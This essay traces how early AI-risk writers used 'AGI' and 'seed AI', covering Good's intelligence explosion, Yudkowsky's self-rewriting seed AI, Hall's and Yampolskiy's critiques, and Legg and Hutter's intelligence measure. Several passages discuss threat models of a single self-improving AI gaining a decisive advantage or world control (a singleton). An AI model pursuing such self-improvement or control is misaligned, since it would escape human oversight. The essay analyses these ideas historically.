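# Seed AI and the self-improving agent: what early AI risk writing meant by "AGI"

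## Three meanings of AGI and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine intelligence that works across many kinds of task, unlike a chess program or a translation system. Writers on AI agree on little beyond that. Between about 1999 and 2014, a small group of them argued that a machine able to redesign itself could surpass everyone else, with disastrous results if it had the wrong goals. The main writers were Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reader with a different idea of AGI can easily think their texts are about something else. Most uses of the term fall into three senses.

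In the research-program sense, AGI is the system a field aims to build, one that learns and solves problems across many domains, including new ones. The researchers who named the field in the 2000s meant roughly this. DeepMind's long-term aim is similar. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes it as "developing more general and capable problem-solving systems".

In the economic sense, AGI is reached when machines can do most paid work as well as people. The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In principle, an investigator could check this job by job without a theory of intelligence. The definition doesn't specify how the machines work, how many there are, or what goals they have, if any.

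In the strategic-actor sense, AGI is one goal-directed system that can improve itself until it outmatches all rivals. This sense matters most for the early risk literature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts and lists "autonomous goal-pursuit" and "recursive self-improvement" as separate members. The early risk writers combined both properties in a single machine and added the claim that it could outmatch all rivals.

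Researchers disagree about whether this variety is a problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as a defect, because without a shared rule each company can choose a threshold that suits its commercial or regulatory interests. One of its examples is the 2023 dispute over "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, in which the parties largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether that counted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the disagreement over definitions as legitimate, since any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Whichever side is right, an argument about AGI can be sound as long as it uses the word with the same meaning throughout.

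### Equivocation

Equivocation is the fallacy of changing a key word's meaning partway through an argument. Texas State University's teaching page *Equivocation* gives this example: laws imply lawgivers, there are laws in nature, therefore there must be a cosmic lawgiver. "Law" means an enactment in the first premise and a regularity in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

The same thing can happen with AGI:

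1. There is an even chance that AGI will arrive by 2047.
2. When AGI arrives, it will redesign itself and soon outmatch every rival.
3. So there is an even chance that, by 2047 or soon after, a machine will outmatch every rival.

Someone defending the claim about 2047 would probably cite a survey, such as the one Sarma and colleagues summarize. In that survey, AI researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. That is close to the economic sense of "AGI". Someone defending the claim about redesign would cite Yudkowsky or Bostrom, who were writing about the strategic actor. Each premise may be well supported in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow because the two senses differ.

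The argument should explicitly state its missing premise, which is that machines able to do people's work will include, or will soon lead to, one that has goals, can redesign itself, and gains a lead that rivals cannot close. This premise may be true, but it needs its own evidence, which a survey about tasks does not provide.

Even small changes in wording greatly change the forecast dates. When the same survey asked about the "full automation of labor", which also requires that businesses put the machines to use, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 wargames also recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Better definitions would not end the disagreement, however. According to the same review, people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same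 organizations, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the best-known argument that broad ability leads to runaway improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), and Yudkowsky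 (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both quote this passage but end the quotation before the proviso.

There are two steps here, and they have very different standing.

Under Good's definition, design ability follows from generality, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at engineering. This doesn't follow under OpenAI's charter, which requires only that AGI outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Few people design AI systems for a living, so a machine could meet that standard and still be mediocre at designing them.

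**Design ability compounds.** This is a claim about the world, and Good simply called its result unquestionable. The first round of improvement requires almost no further assumptions. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it can design something better than itself. Later rounds require what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

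Whether repeated self-improvement produces an explosion depends on the returns at each step. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the original machine. Now suppose, following an example from Chalmers, that returns diminish, so that a gain of 10 percent is followed by gains of 5 percent and then 2.5 percent. If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point, even though each generation improves on the last. Chalmers adds that the argument depends on the scale of measurement, since a version that succeeds on one scale will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He also allows that the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Good's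 definition rules out that last possibility for his own machine, but it does not show that the first very capable machines will fit the definition.

Good had published an earlier version of the argument that omits the generality step. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) supposed only that someone designs a "good enough" machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and puts it to work designing a better one. A narrow machine could start this process if it were good at designing machines.

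The lecture also differs from the later risk literature in the number of machines involved. Good expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones", with no single winner. He did worry about the machines' aims. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. But the explosion requires only that the machines do the design work, whether for their own purposes or because someone told them to. In the 1965 paper, Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, which counts against his timing but doesn't affect his reasoning about design.

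### Three imaginary machines

The three senses are easiest to keep apart with cases built to separate them.

Machine A, the office suite, is a large collection of services that together do every office job. It has no goals of its own and no access to its own code. Machine B, the learner, is a single system that can learn any subject at about the speed of a human student, but it cannot redesign itself. Machine C, the programmer, writes excellent software, makes long plans and rewrites itself, but it is poor at most jobs.

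| Machine | Research-program sense | Economic sense | Strategic-actor sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the office suite | No | Yes, if office work is most of paid work | No |
| B, the learner | Yes | Not at first | No |
| C, the programmer | No | No | Yes, if its rewriting keeps paying off |

A, the office suite, could disrupt the labour market without learning anything. If a new profession appeared, A would have no service for it until somebody built one. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system of this sort might qualify as AGI on an economic definition while lacking the autonomous goal-pursuit that raises safety concerns. A is still relevant to Good's argument. "Every office job" includes the job of AI engineer, so A's owners could use that service to develop a better A and install it themselves. Improvement could then compound through the company that runs A, even though A has no goals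 of its own and no access to its code.

Researchers in the field would most readily recognize the learner, B, as AGI. On its first day it can do hardly any paid work, and it might need years to learn each profession, as a person would. Copies of a trained B could later pass the economic threshold, so the two definitions might be met some years apart. B could also study machine design and help build a successor. But at human speed and human level it would be one more engineer, and Good's 1965 argument depends on a machine that surpasses human engineers.

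The programmer, C, fails both tests of breadth, but it is the only one of the three that might count as a strategic actor. Good's 1965 argument does not apply to C, because C does not surpass people at everything, though the 1959 version might. According to Chalmers, C would need an ability that amplifies itself, for which he suggests programming, and that ability would have to correlate with the ones people care about, such as doing science or taking over the world. If better programming does not improve C's grasp of physics or politics, C becomes only an astonishing programmer. Chalmers accepts that in principle the path to superintelligence need not start at the human level, but he doubts it is obvious that there will be less intelligent systems able to start on it.

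So each machine counts as AGI in exactly one sense, at least at first. The definitions don't determine the order in which such machines would appear, and a forecast for one doesn't apply to the others.

### Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and singleton

Three more terms recur in the literature, referring to a mechanism, a period of time and a political outcome. A writer can believe in any one of them while doubting the others.

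*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement in which each gain raises the system's ability to make further gains. An AI that makes a payroll program 20 percent faster is not an example, because the payroll program does not help with the next improvement. The process may run inside one machine that edits its own code, as with the programmer, or along a line of machines that each design the next, which is what Good mostly had in mind. It may also involve a laboratory whose staff use AI to build better AI. Sarma and colleagues put the threshold of concern at systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. In their account, an AI that helps with code or experiments, or supplies training data for later models, contributes to its own improvement only in limited ways.

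*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. Writers call it "hard" or "fast" when it happens too quickly for people to respond. Estimates of its length vary widely. Chalmers conservatively chose "within decades" for each stage, but noted that some people would say days for the last one.

He also separates growth in intelligence from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not smarter. He illustrates the latter with a calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later disowned. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would stop the process before speed became infinite. Yudkowsky also distinguishes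 the intelligence explosion from a general speedup of the economy, which could happen without any agent smarter than the smartest human.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton need not involve AI, since a sufficiently powerful world government would qualify. A fast takeoff does not guarantee a singleton, because many machines might take off together, as Good expected in 1959. For a fast takeoff to produce a singleton, a single project has to get far enough ahead to take control of the world, a lead that Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage.

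Early texts on AI risk often used terms other than "AGI" for the danger they described. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, used "intelligence explosion". Bostrom wrote of "superintelligence", and Yudkowsky used "seed AI" in his earliest designs.

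## 1999 to 2002: seed AI as a machine to be built

The term "seed AI" comes from a project that its inventor hoped to carry out himself. In November 1999, Rob Harris complained on an internet mailing list about talk of seed AI becoming a "self aware nemesis of humanity". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, replied on 24 November that he had invented the term and was certainly not worried about that. He wrote that the whole point of a seed AI was to reach intelligence beyond the human. He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limit of the available hardware or is intelligent enough to create nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), which he called "rapid infrastructure".

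This definition covers only what the machine can do to itself. It leaves out rivals and control of the world and specifies no goals, so it includes only one element of the strategic actor.

The term was at least fourteen months old by then. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a long design document in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* and gave "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles. He credited the philosopher Max More with prompting the document by challenging the claim that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level. In much of his writing about seed AI over the next four years, he answered that challenge.

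### The project

In June 1999, Yudkowsky called building the machine his life goal in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to do it. "Singularity" here means the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was most likely to wipe out humanity and that AI had to arrive first. Open-source volunteers would write the core of the program, and businesses would adopt it as a programming aid. A new nonprofit, the future Singularity Institute, would pay for the prototype and the final stage. The seed AI would be "initially dumber than human". Yudkowsky's best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb and had done promising work in areas from game-playing to circuit design. After the Institute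 opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was out of date and that a private research team would probably design the seed AI instead.

The plan also contains an early example of AI as a strategic actor, one Yudkowsky hoped for. The plan's stated goal is the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". A machine that could stop anyone on Earth from starting a nanotechnological war would need much of the power that later texts describe as the danger.

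Others on the list had already raised that danger. In late 1998 Billy Brown agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of people could impose lasting artificial constraints on a self-modifying system that complex. He thought building one would be extremely dangerous, and asked why anyone should do it. He proposed a similar but non-sentient AI as a tool for solving problems, including how to write better AIs. It would improve less steeply, but people could have it sooner and might use it to enhance human abilities in time to avoid an "AI takes over the world" scenario.

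### General intelligence comes first

Yudkowsky expected most of the work of building a seed AI to come before its rewriting of its own code paid off. In a February 2002 post, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, he guessed that 80 percent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into making the AI self-improving, and 10 percent into making it "Friendly", his word for an AI whose goals are good for people. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong instead describes an AGI that would probably begin with "minimal intelligence" and reach human level over many rounds of rewriting its code.

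In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the order for building the AI he described in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* the same year. In the first stage, the programmers get the parts working separately, then get them to produce a single thought worked out in advance. Next the AI has to form its own concepts, moving from "three billiard balls" to "three" and eventually to "number". He guessed that it could learn tic-tac-toe somewhere along the way. Any self-modification during this stage is unintelligent, like Eurisko's. In the second stage, the AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code. The third stage brings its skills, above all its design skills, up to human level, or gives it more hardware, until it surpasses that level.

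The same post defines a "hard takeoff" more narrowly than most later writers do. The takeoff has begun when the AI is on a path of self-improvement that needs no significant human input and won't halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. Yudkowsky insisted that an AI starting to modify its own code is not enough. He thought the takeoff would probably come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equalled a human. For safety, he wrote, the AI's builders should assume that the takeoff could come in the first or second stage.

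"General" therefore does not mean "human-level" in these texts. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the fullest statement of the idea, Yudkowsky expects a successful project to start from a "complete but imbecilic mind", with all the necessary parts present in crude form. LessWrong's "minimal intelligence" is compatible with that if it means a feeble but complete mind, but not if it means a simple loop out of which a mind emerges. Yudkowsky called self-improvement a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He conceded that general intelligence might not be strictly necessary, since evolution had none and still produced us. This disturbed him because he could not see how to fit a process without deliberation into any human moral framework.

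Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to be something like AGI in the research-program sense before its self-improvement had much effect. The seed AI of 2002 therefore differs from Machine C, the imaginary programmer that rewrites itself but is poor at most jobs.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky wrote the 2002 paper for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Most of the paper is a theory of how the parts of a mind fit together. Part III is about what might happen after somebody has some success in building one.

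It starts by contrasting seed AI with evolution, which is good at polishing small parts but cannot make two changes that work together unless each also helps on its own. Evolution also never goes back and reorganizes its code. Deliberate thought came last in human history, so the older parts of the brain had little time to adapt to it. An AI need not develop this way, because whatever intelligence it has at any point, however slight, can help build the rest.

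Yudkowsky divides any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, which is the set of things it improves. In *weak* self-improvement, items in the content base make one another more useful, but the improver stays the same. He gives two examples. In human evolution, natural selection acted on genes without becoming more intelligent. In culture, knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it have hardly changed in 50,000 years. In *strong* self-improvement, changes to the content base also make the improver more intelligent. He knew of no example in nature. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* records that he had already drawn this distinction in a 1998 thread, where he described humans as "A" optimized by "B" and a seed AI as "C" optimized by "C".

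Yudkowsky declined to predict that strong self-improvement would bring exponential growth at once. Culture grew exponentially because the human brain, which was already powerful, worked on it from the beginning. A seed AI starts with a very weak improver, so its growth could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

The paper explains the mechanism with a concept it calls self-encapsulation. Suppose the AI rewrites the routine that searches its memory, so that the routine is now partly its own work. If the programmers then make the AI more intelligent in some other way, it may be able to go back and write a better routine. This second gain need not lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small components, the further gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve directly. The size of these gains depends on how much of itself the AI has already rewritten,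 so self-improvement comes in degrees.

A seed AI is also limited at the start, because a weak AI is as bad at understanding itself as it is at understanding any other complicated system. It must begin by improving small parts of itself for which the programmers have supplied a clear measure of success. Even that could be useful, because people get bored with such work.

### From optimizing compiler to near-equal

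The paper then divides the AI's development into "epochs". It gives several lists, since an AI might be further along in one respect than in another. Three of the lists have four steps each and begin with the optimizing compiler, an ordinary tool that translates a program into machine instructions and makes it run faster.

| Epoch | What the AI understands about its code | What its self-improvement yields | Who drives progress |
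|---|---|---|---|
| First | It can transform code but not the underlying method | A fixed set of routines finds what it can, then has nothing left to do | The programmers, who gain no more from the AI than from a compiler |
| Second | It grasps simple design purposes, such as what two versions of a data structure have in common | More computing power buys a few more gains, at exponentially rising cost | The programmers, while the AI improves a handful of components |
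| Third | It can connect a method with a simple measure of its usefulness, and so could invent and test new ones | Many small gains are always in view, but only the programmers' changes open up new kinds | The programmers supply nearly all the creativity, though the AI may do much of the work |
| Fourth | It can trace how code and thought processes add up to intelligence, and could add a new process | Some gains make it smarter and bring further gains into view | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

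Another list covers overall intelligence, from "tool-level" AI, which does what its programmers directly specify or learns within one domain, through "prehuman" to "infrahuman" AI. Yudkowsky counts an AI as infrahuman if people who talk to it recognize a mind at the other end.

In the table's third epoch, an AI can invent new methods, but they aren't necessarily better than the ones its programmers would have written. That depends on how good the AI and the programmers each are at the task and how much effort each puts in. An AI could therefore do a large share of the work on its own code while people still made nearly all of the progress.

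The lists stop just short of human equivalence. Yudkowsky admits this and attributes it to a taboo in the field, where researchers had learned from failed promises not to discuss the subject. The obvious next steps are an AI that contributes as much as its programmers, and then one that contributes more. The stage after that is open-ended self-improvement, in which each set of gains enables the AI to find the next without its programmers.

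Yudkowsky thought people are bad at programming because our ancestors never had to do it. We have no sense for code as we do for shapes, and he compared a programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. He thought that if designers gave an AI a sensory system for code, it might program better than people while still being inferior to them in most other ways.

### Would AI stay at the human level?

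Yudkowsky answered More's challenge by arguing that human-equivalent AI could not last, although AI below or above that level could. Human intelligence, he argued, is not a natural ceiling. We find ourselves looking at this level because we are the first species on our line clever enough to develop a science of intelligence. An AI could advance by several routes, including better programming, more or faster hardware, and changes it makes to itself. For it to reach our level and remain there, every route would have to stop at exactly that level, which he considered too much of a coincidence.

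He supported this by comparing the growth of brains and computers. In the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to the size expected in a primate. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might not have to wait that long, since new funding could buy it hundreds of times as much hardware.

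This is a strong argument against the view that AI will reach the human level and stay there permanently. No one has given a reason why the limit on all possible minds should be exactly the level evolution had reached when people invented computers.

The coincidence argument is much weaker as an argument that AI will pass the human level *quickly*, because progress can be slow throughout without stopping at any point. Suppose that an outstanding engineer is twice as able as a mediocre one on some scale. An AI that improves by 10 percent a year covers that distance in a little over seven years, and one that improves by 10 percent a week covers it in a little over seven weeks. The argument is equally compatible with both rates. Choosing between them requires knowing how much further improvement each improvement triggers. In the paper, Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes whose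 spacing nobody had measured, and wrote that he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement begins or how fast it goes after that. In the 1998 debate, he had expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks" (*Re: Human AI to superhuman*) and could only guess where the first bottleneck would be.

A slowdown near the human level might also have an ordinary cause. Humans build and teach an AI, and they wrote most of what it can read. It could plausibly learn what somebody already knows much faster than it could discover what nobody knows, in which case its progress would slow roughly where human knowledge ends. The slowdown need not be permanent, but it could prolong the near-human stage.

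There is also no single "human level" of ability. Yudkowsky expected AIs to have a different balance of strengths from ours, so a machine equal to a person at everything might never exist. If AI overtakes people in one skill after another over many years, there is no single moment when it passes them, and a quick passage through the human level becomes hard to define. Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that, by reasonable standards, some existing systems are already generally intelligent. If they are right, general intelligence can exist for some time without setting off rapid self-improvement. That would count against the expectation of an instant takeoff, but it is consistent with the 2002 paper, which does not claim that general intelligence is enough to start the process.

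### One AI per project, and a good thing too

In a list of the advantages that artificial minds might have, Yudkowsky remarks that perhaps no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. He argues that people cooperate on hard problems because nobody can build one big human. Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, so a project that had the choice would prefer one bigger brain.

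This is an early source of the idea of a single system that outgrows everyone, but it covers only how one project would use its own machines. It does not imply that there will be only one project, or that one will get far ahead of the others. In the same passage, Yudkowsky suggests that AIs might share thoughts, memories and skills directly, and that the sharp distinction between a group and an individual might be peculiar to humans. If so, it may not matter much whether a project runs one AI or a thousand.

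The paper ends with a favorable view of self-improving AI, which may surprise readers who know later work on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that he pursued general intelligence as a means to seed AI, and seed AI as a means to AI beyond the human level, because he believed civilization would benefit greatly and would soon need greater intelligence to survive. He added that he would not have written about self-improving minds if he believed they were "inherently a bad thing".

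### Hall: an equal is not enough

Yudkowsky thought it would be "biological chauvinism" to hold that people could bring an AI up to their own level but that the AI could never learn to improve its own code. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, found a gap in this argument. If people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI can also build its equal, but it does not follow that either can go on building better ones without limit. Hall called the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program. He asked whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it.

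There was considerable evidence against seed AI. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they try. People learn quickly in childhood and then level off. AI researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs since the 1950s, and all had stalled, including Eurisko, which got further than most. Many in the field spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy". There was also a theoretical argument that a system needs built-in assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, and that stronger assumptions narrow the range of things it can learn.

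Hall nevertheless concluded that universality is possible, mainly because of the scientific community. An individual scientist forgets, ages and gets stuck in old ideas, but science as a whole has replaced its basic theories many times and shows no sign of an upper limit. If a machine can do what one person does, then a collection of machines can do what science does. This argument is suggestive but not proof, since science may have a limit that it has not yet reached.

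The example is also a problem for Yudkowsky's distinction. He classed the growth of knowledge as weak self-improvement because the brain stays constant, while Hall saw science and technology as a positive feedback of self-improvement. They disagree about what counts as the improver. Yudkowsky is right if it is the brain, but if it is the whole community, with its instruments, methods and training, then the improver has been getting better for centuries and strong self-improvement has a precedent, though a slow one.

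Hall concluded from this that unlimited feedback can't start until human-level AIs rise to the level of research scientists and there is a community of them. A community can try many sets of assumptions, while a single mind may settle into a bad one and never get out. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than Bostrom and others feared. Yudkowsky regarded a group as a poor substitute for one larger mind, so he and Hall disagreed about whether a variety of minds can do something that a single larger mind cannot.

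Hall agreed that a human-level machine would not stay at human *speed*. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. This assumes that computing power doubles every year. With Yudkowsky's doubling time of 18 months, the figure is about 100. Either speedup would be enough to change the world, even if the quality of thought did not improve.

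Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". In fact, AI's ability to program has grown at least roughly in step with its other abilities, which counts against his prediction. It also does not support the idea of a special sense for code, which led Yudkowsky to expect programming to run well ahead of other abilities.

### Yampolskiy's survey of limits

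Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) collected the known obstacles to such a machine. It defines "weak" and "strong" self-improvement differently from Yudkowsky. In the paper, weak self-improvement tunes a program without giving it a fundamentally better method, and it soon runs into diminishing returns. A program that speeds up other programs, applied to itself, might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and soon nothing. Strong self-improvement repeatedly replaces the method itself and in theory escapes diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's strong process can still stall, so a reader who combines the two definitions will assume that it escapes diminishing returns, which is the point in dispute.

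Some of the obstacles are much stronger than others. Physics limits how much any computer can do, and some problems leave no room for improvement. Checkers, for instance, has a complete solution, so extra intelligence can't produce better play. These limits are real but distant, and Yampolskiy accepts that a machine's intelligence could stop well short of infinity and still look superintelligent to us.

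Testing is a more immediate problem. A change that makes an AI better at chess may make it worse at poker, so the AI needs some overall measure to tell whether a new version is an improvement. It also needs a test that works for successors more intelligent than itself, which nobody knew how to write. Errors may also build up, because a bug that does no visible harm can survive into the next version and combine with others until the AI misjudges its successors or breaks down.

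An AI may also be too complex for its own intelligence to understand, as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. An AI that does understand itself might lose that ability as it grows, if its complexity increases faster than its understanding. This is a direct threat to the seed AI of 1999, which by definition understands its own source code, but less of one to a laboratory that improves its AI by trial and error.

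Yampolskiy also tries to prove that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can change itself so as to solve a problem, it could already solve that problem, so the change adds nothing. This relies on a very loose sense of "could". A person who cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers in a second can still build a useful calculator that does. Self-improvement matters for what a machine can do in the time available, which the proof does not address.

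In 1999 the seed AI was a machine "initially dumber than human". In the later survey, Yampolskiy instead assumes that it is the smartest AGI in the world, since otherwise people would use the smarter one as the seed. He guesses that it would need roughly human intelligence to begin.

Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete. He no longer thought the theory in the 2002 paper was useful for building an AI, though he still considered it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He kept the argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rewrite itself to become more intelligent, and went on to study what would happen to its goals when it did.

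## 2002 to 2008: the researchers who named AGI and what they meant by it

At least two people came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" independently. The earlier was Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, in a draft paper called *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud applied the phrase to AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems had to be able to do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

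Gubrud's definition is close to the economic sense but includes military work. He argued that people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, and that a fully automated war machine would remove that limit. His definition did not include self-improvement, which he raised separately, citing the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, as something AI systems might do once they could work as engineers.

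The rivals in Gubrud's paper are states, which use the machines as equipment. He thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead in nanotechnology, and he applied most of his argument to advanced AI as well. His worst case was a very powerful technology "divided against itself" in the hands of hostile governments.

### A title for a book

The field got its name from Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally called "Real AI", a title he considered too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. He also objected to "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because it implied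 that existing programs were weak and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it in a different sense, concerning whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned only some years later of Gubrud's paper, which had already used the term "artificial general intelligence".

Yudkowsky's seed AI paper, written for the same book, helps to date the name. He announced a draft on 21 April 2002 in a post headed *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. If the phrase came from Legg, he must have suggested it by then, and the editors seem to have first used it in the book's subtitle. The abbreviation was in use by August. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, also written for the book, described AGI as a system that acquires a very wide range of knowledge and skills on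 its own and improves its own cognitive ability through "self-directed learning".

### The 2007 volume

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a previously unnamed body of work. They defined AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in different contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", which made up most of the field and builds programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. They also distinguished it from purely theoretical research that offers no route to working software.

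The definition therefore included some autonomy from the start. The editors' introduction goes further and describes a program that "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", as well as its own strengths and weaknesses.

Other researchers were holding workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence", but the editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, rejected that label. Like Yudkowsky, they doubted that machines built on different principles would have a single human level to reach. They also doubted that human intelligence is very general. Most people, for instance, are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. On this view, generality comes in degrees and no particular degree marks the arrival of AGI, whereas the economic sense of the term sets a threshold.

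The editors let contributors define intelligence in their own ways. They defined it as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". Pei Wang, who wrote one of the chapters, defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which led the editors to propose a second quantity, "efficient intelligence". On a hypothetical IQ test for computers, a program that scores 500 while running on 5,000 machines would be more intelligent, but less efficiently intelligent, than one that scores 100 on a single machine. The distinction matters for self-improvement because a project can raise its system's score by buying more computers without getting better at designing intelligent systems.

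Yudkowsky's paper is the book's last chapter, beginning on page 389, with its section on seed AI beginning on page 476. The research-program sense and the beginnings of the strategic-actor sense therefore appeared in the same book. The introduction treats seed AI as a special case of AGI. It describes a seed AI as "an AGI system" that keeps improving its own code and so rises "gradually through exponentially increasing levels of intelligence". The chapter itself is less definite, since Yudkowsky declined to predict exponential growth at the outset. The editors added that his theory of how a mind works could stand without the idea of seed AI.

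### Legg and Hutter's measure

The preface concedes that "general intelligence" is not fully well defined and points to the work of Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber for a mathematical account. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses Hutter's theory to define a single numerical score for any agent's intelligence. It formalizes each part of the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

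Legg and Hutter described an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a number of rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter thought that any game, problem or test could seemingly be put in this form.

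The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from the history so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
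- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted total.

Suppose there are only two environments. One is a simple game that rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", and its shortest description is 3 bits long. The other is a board game whose shortest description is 10 bits long. A learner does well at the simple game and badly at the board game, while a specialist plays the board game perfectly and can do nothing else.

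| Agent | Reward in the alternation game (weight 1/8) | Reward in the board game (weight 1/1,024) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1001 |
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |

The learner scores about a hundred times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. This fits the 2007 volume's contrast between AGI and narrow AI.

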